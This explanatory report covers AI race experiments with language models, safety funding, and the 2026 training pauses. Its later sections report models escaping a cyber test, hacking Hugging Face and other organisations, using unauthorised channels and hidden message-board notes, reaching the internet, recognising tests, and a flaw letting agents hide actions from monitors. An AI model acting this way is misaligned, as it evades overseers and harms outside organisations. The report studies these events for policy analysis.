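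### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues including Fernández Domingos and Han, August 2026) compared 340 of the human players with seven language models playing the same game. Each model raced against a copy of itself.

Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 22% and 33% of the time. Google's three models, all from its Gemini Flash line, ranged from 73% to 83%.

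The models behind these averages played very differently. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the 10% maximum risk and almost never at 90%. That is close to what a pair maximising its joint earnings would do, though it is easier to coordinate with a copy of oneself than with a stranger. Gemini 3 Flash also chose Unsafe less often as the risk rose, falling from 100% of choices to 54%. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe between 12% and 15% of the time at all three risk levels.

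People varied much more than any single model did. A computer program sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. So a model whose average is close to the human one, such as GPT-5.4-nano, can still be a poor stand-in for human players.

Pham and colleagues told some of the models how willing their company's head was to take risks. Moving from the most cautious description to the least cautious one raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. The models' choices therefore depend partly on what the researchers told them.

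It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the game, because the researchers tested comprehension on a different, much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. That model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but was right only 22% of the time when it had to update the state of the race and 17% when it had to calculate expected earnings.

Theory often predicts that more competitors mean less safety. Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using only the two OpenAI models:

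| Model | Unsafe choices with three players | With four | With five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily less safe as the number of players grew. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe far more often here than in its two-player races, where it did so 50% to 58% of the time, but the payoffs changed along with the number of rivals. When everyone is Safe in a round, each player gains 1 unit in a two-player race but loses 0.2 units in a five-player race. A tie for the prize yields 50 units with two players and 20 with five. Each combination of model, risk level and group size also had only ten races.

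Being behind had no consistent effect in these larger races. When the prompt didn't describe the company's head, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. When the prompt described the head as very willing to take risks, it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that the order reversed because the players that choose Unsafe most often also move fastest, so they tend to be the ones in the lead.

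## What AI developers and governments spend and do

Donors expect to give about $1.8 billion to AI safety in 2026, or one dollar for every $400 that four of the largest technology companies plan to invest. This comparison leaves out what AI developers spend on safety, which could easily be several times as much as donors give. The developers' conduct is easier to observe than their budgets. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training or releases in 2026, so developers do sometimes put safety ahead of speed. But the training pauses lasted weeks, and most followed incidents that outsiders could see.

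### Donors, staff and public institutes

*AI safety funder bulletin*, an online digest from summer 2026, lists the main donors. Its figures, often best guesses from public information, total about $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving, financed mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, accounts for more than half of this in both years. Two other large sums for 2026 are extrapolations. The digest estimates $350 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, by doubling what it moved in the first half of the year. It also projects $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI and had made $130 million in grants by then.

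Some of this money has little to do with catastrophe. The OpenAI Foundation also pays for work on how AI affects young people, and the Swiss funder Macroscopic supports research on the welfare of AI systems. The digest counts some money twice, when one funder gives through another, and it leaves out Coefficient's unpublished grants. The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* put global spending in 2024 at just over $100 million, without giving a source. The two totals probably count different things, since donations are unlikely to have grown fivefold in one year.

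*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in September 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research, and the rest did other work such as policy. The analysis relies on guesses about what fraction of each organisation's staff worked on safety, and acknowledges that some guesses may be too high. A commenter thought the count probably missed a significant part of the field.

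Governments have started institutes that test AI systems and study their risks. Britain announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. In 2024, Canada promised C$50 million over five years for a similar body, and the US Congress allowed up to $10 million for an American one. These start-up allocations are now two or three years old, and the institutes also study lesser harms such as fraud, so the figures give only a rough idea of current public spending.

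### What developers spend

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) estimates that monitoring OpenAI's models uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. Automatic detectors check every step a model takes and pass suspicious activity to AI investigators that use more computing power. The 20% applies only to monitored work, so if that work took up a quarter of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring would use about 5% of the total, the same share that Gan assumes developers give to safety research. But monitoring differs from research, and it mostly protects against the models OpenAI is running now.

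Anthropic has disclosed that dozens of its engineers have moved from making models more capable to alignment, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees are following them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Together they number about 150, equal to a quarter of all the technical safety researchers in the 2025 count.

Developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on data centres, which Bengio and colleagues describe as a bet that computing power will remain important. Tom's Hardware reported after the first quarter of 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year. By comparison, 1% of US output, the least that Jones recommends, is over $310 billion, according to Gilson.

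| | Amount in a year | Multiple of expected donations in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Donations in 2025 | $0.55 billion | 0.3 |
| Expected donations in 2026 | $1.8 billion | 1 |
| 1% of the four companies' capital spending | $7.25 billion | 4 |
| 1% of US output | $310 billion | 170 |
| The four companies' capital spending | $725 billion | 400 |

If developers spent an amount equal to 1% of this investment on safety, that would be four times as much as all the donors spend together. An estimate of total safety spending therefore depends mainly on the developers' budgets, which are the least certain part of it.

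### Whether the spending is too low

Jones told Gilson that the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The gap in the table seems to support him, but current spending is too low only if spending more would do enough good.

Useful projects may be scarce. The OpenAI Foundation has two people distributing an expected $250 million, and Coefficient has 70 distributing $1 billion. If the field had not grown since 2025, expected donations in 2026 would be about $1.6 million per person working in it, including those whom AI companies pay. Experienced researchers and people who can judge proposals may therefore be harder to find than money. More money could still pay for training such people over several years, so scarcity is a better argument against a sudden increase in spending than against a gradual one.

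Developers may also record safety work as product work. OpenAI defines alignment as making AI systems behave as intended and respond to human oversight, which customers want too. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make the models harder to steal. This security work lowers the risk of misuse, but any company would protect its most valuable property. A developer's safety budget could look very small or very large depending on whether we count such work.

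The optimal level of safety spending is also disputed. Jones's model puts it anywhere from zero to 16% of output for existential risks between 1% and 10%, when every year's cost is counted. Nobody has measured how much an additional dollar of spending would reduce the risk.

The way the industry works gives stronger reasons to expect a shortfall. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) finds that developers do too little safety research because they pay large costs up front while rivals share the benefits. They also compete for market share, and an accident at one company would damage the reputation of all of them. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, so he has an interest in finding problems that insurance could correct. But he also finds that market forces already give companies some reason to prevent small accidents and product faults, which fits Tsoy's result.

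In 2025, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing AI's most serious risks, according to Bengio and colleagues. Most such efforts are still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have started to require some of them by law.

### Two promises

In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would give 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team studying how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received close to the promised amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for more computing power.

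This promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023 and did not grow with the company. If OpenAI's computing power had doubled every year since, the promised amount would be only 2.5% of the total in 2026. OpenAI's present monitoring costs are also about 20%, but of a different quantity, so they do not fulfil the promise.

Anthropic's safety policy used to commit the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Semafor reported that the company had dropped this commitment and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* predicts this behavior, since a leader in its model can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. The new policy probably describes more accurately what a company will do under pressure, but it also restrains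 the company less when the race is closer.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test of their cyberattack abilities and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared systems and reached the internet. OpenAI says a research model used only inside the company was mainly responsible.

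OpenAI then stopped its most advanced models from running in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until late August. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns. The company said the new safeguards responded both to the attack and to its finding that an unreleased model, Astra, might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks. OpenAI's own policy required a pause in that case, and the company followed it.

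In September, another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that training resumed 11 days later. During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these flaws before resuming training.

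That month, OpenAI also halted the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. The company said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

After reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic announced in July that its Claude models had hacked three organisations. It stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

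In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company wanted better security and alignment first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company is taking voluntary steps towards the laws he wants.

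| Developer and month | What it held back | For how long | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced in August | Reinforcement learning on models for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face attack and warnings about Astra |
| Anthropic, announced in August | Riskier reinforcement learning and outside cyber tests | Several weeks | Attacks on three organisations |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | A model reached the internet |
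| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date announced | Unauthorised behaviour |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Anthropic |

None of these was a complete stop. OpenAI continued smaller training runs in August, and Anthropic's smaller research continues, which will make up for some of its delay. A LessWrong commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, pointed out that Anthropic is also taking other costly steps, including moving researchers to safety work.

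### The call for a common limit

Amodei published the first part of his essay on 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so they still have the same reasons to race.

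The accord could still encourage restraint by making developers more transparent, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest. Amodei notes that it recommends steps similar to Anthropic's promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers have let evaluators in but have not given them full access, partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators can't reassure a developer's rivals about its newest work if they aren't allowed to see it.

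By the end of November, the United States had passed no new law and done little to enforce the accord, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reposted Axios column. In his second essay, Amodei asked Congress to make restraint compulsory. He proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days after training a new model before using it to help build the next one. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will try a voluntary 14-day version. During that time it will not use the model for research to make later models more capable, but safety work can continue.

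If developers trained four such models in the dangerous period, the proposed waits would add 8 to 12 months at most. The benefit would depend on how much safety research developers did during the waits, as with the delays in Gan's scenario. The exception for safety work could therefore matter as much as the length of the wait.

OpenAI's leaders proposed a different limit on the same day. They want to cap how much smarter than people an AI may be, and developers could raise the cap as their safeguards improved. They did not say what governments should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rule.

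The companies could be making these calls out of self-interest, since all the developers in Gan's model gain from a common rule. The article's Chinese version, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, cites Semafor editor Reed Albergotti, who argues that slowing down would also suit the developers' finances because each better model costs far more than the last. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, disagrees with the calls, and his company would get fewer orders if developers built fewer new models.

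David Sacks, a White House adviser, accuses Amodei of seeking rules whose fixed costs large companies can afford and small ones can't. This worry is reasonable for audits and paperwork. It applies less to a waiting period for the most capable models, because Amodei wants the rules to cover only companies at or near the frontier, though he would let regulators set that threshold.

The companies may also be unable to coordinate without a law. A court could treat competitors that agree to slow down as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. The coordinated industry that economists use as a benchmark may therefore need government permission.

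### Private stakes or visible incidents

The pauses may show that developers have enough to lose to restrain themselves. An escaped model can damage a developer's own systems, expose it to lawsuits and frighten its customers. OpenAI says its new security brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and its monitoring adds a lasting expense. Amodei argues that safety also helps Anthropic recruit. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He has an obvious stake in this account, but a competitive market could reward safety in this way.

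Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day it announced its delay, less than two weeks after they began trading. However, a broker recommended them on the same day and they joined a major share index, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

The delay itself is better evidence. By Gan's formula, if a developer fell six weeks behind two equal rivals, its chance of winning would drop from 33% to about 31%. The racing developers in his model would accept that drop only if each month of waiting lowered the cumulative hazard from their own systems by a large amount, more than 0.083. Anthropic may believe that the danger is that great, or it may count losses to outsiders that Gan's developers ignore. The delay may also reduce its chance of winning by less than the formula suggests, since some research continues.

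The other reading is that developers react briefly to dangers that have become visible. OpenAI's two training pauses fit this reading well. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents had worked together for months and left one another notes on a message board that employees did not know about. OpenAI had not noticed the danger, so it did not slow down during those months. Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

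Even a careful developer may miss some dangers. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested, so tests can miss dangerous abilities. In October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research disclosed a flaw in OpenAI's systems that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its main safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

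The second reading explains most of the pauses better, and Anthropic's November delay is the main exception. That delay was six weeks, less than 3% of the 51 months by which Gan's coordinated industry would slow down in his most dangerous scenario. But at the much lower risks in the researcher surveys, his developers would have little reason to wait, and six weeks could be more than enough.

Developers can also have a private stake in safety and still spend far too little on it. A developer that counts a third of the danger it creates will still stop when the danger to itself is obvious, but it will restart sooner than is good for everyone else. A developer stopping for many months because of a danger that nobody outside had seen would be a better test. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its security by January.
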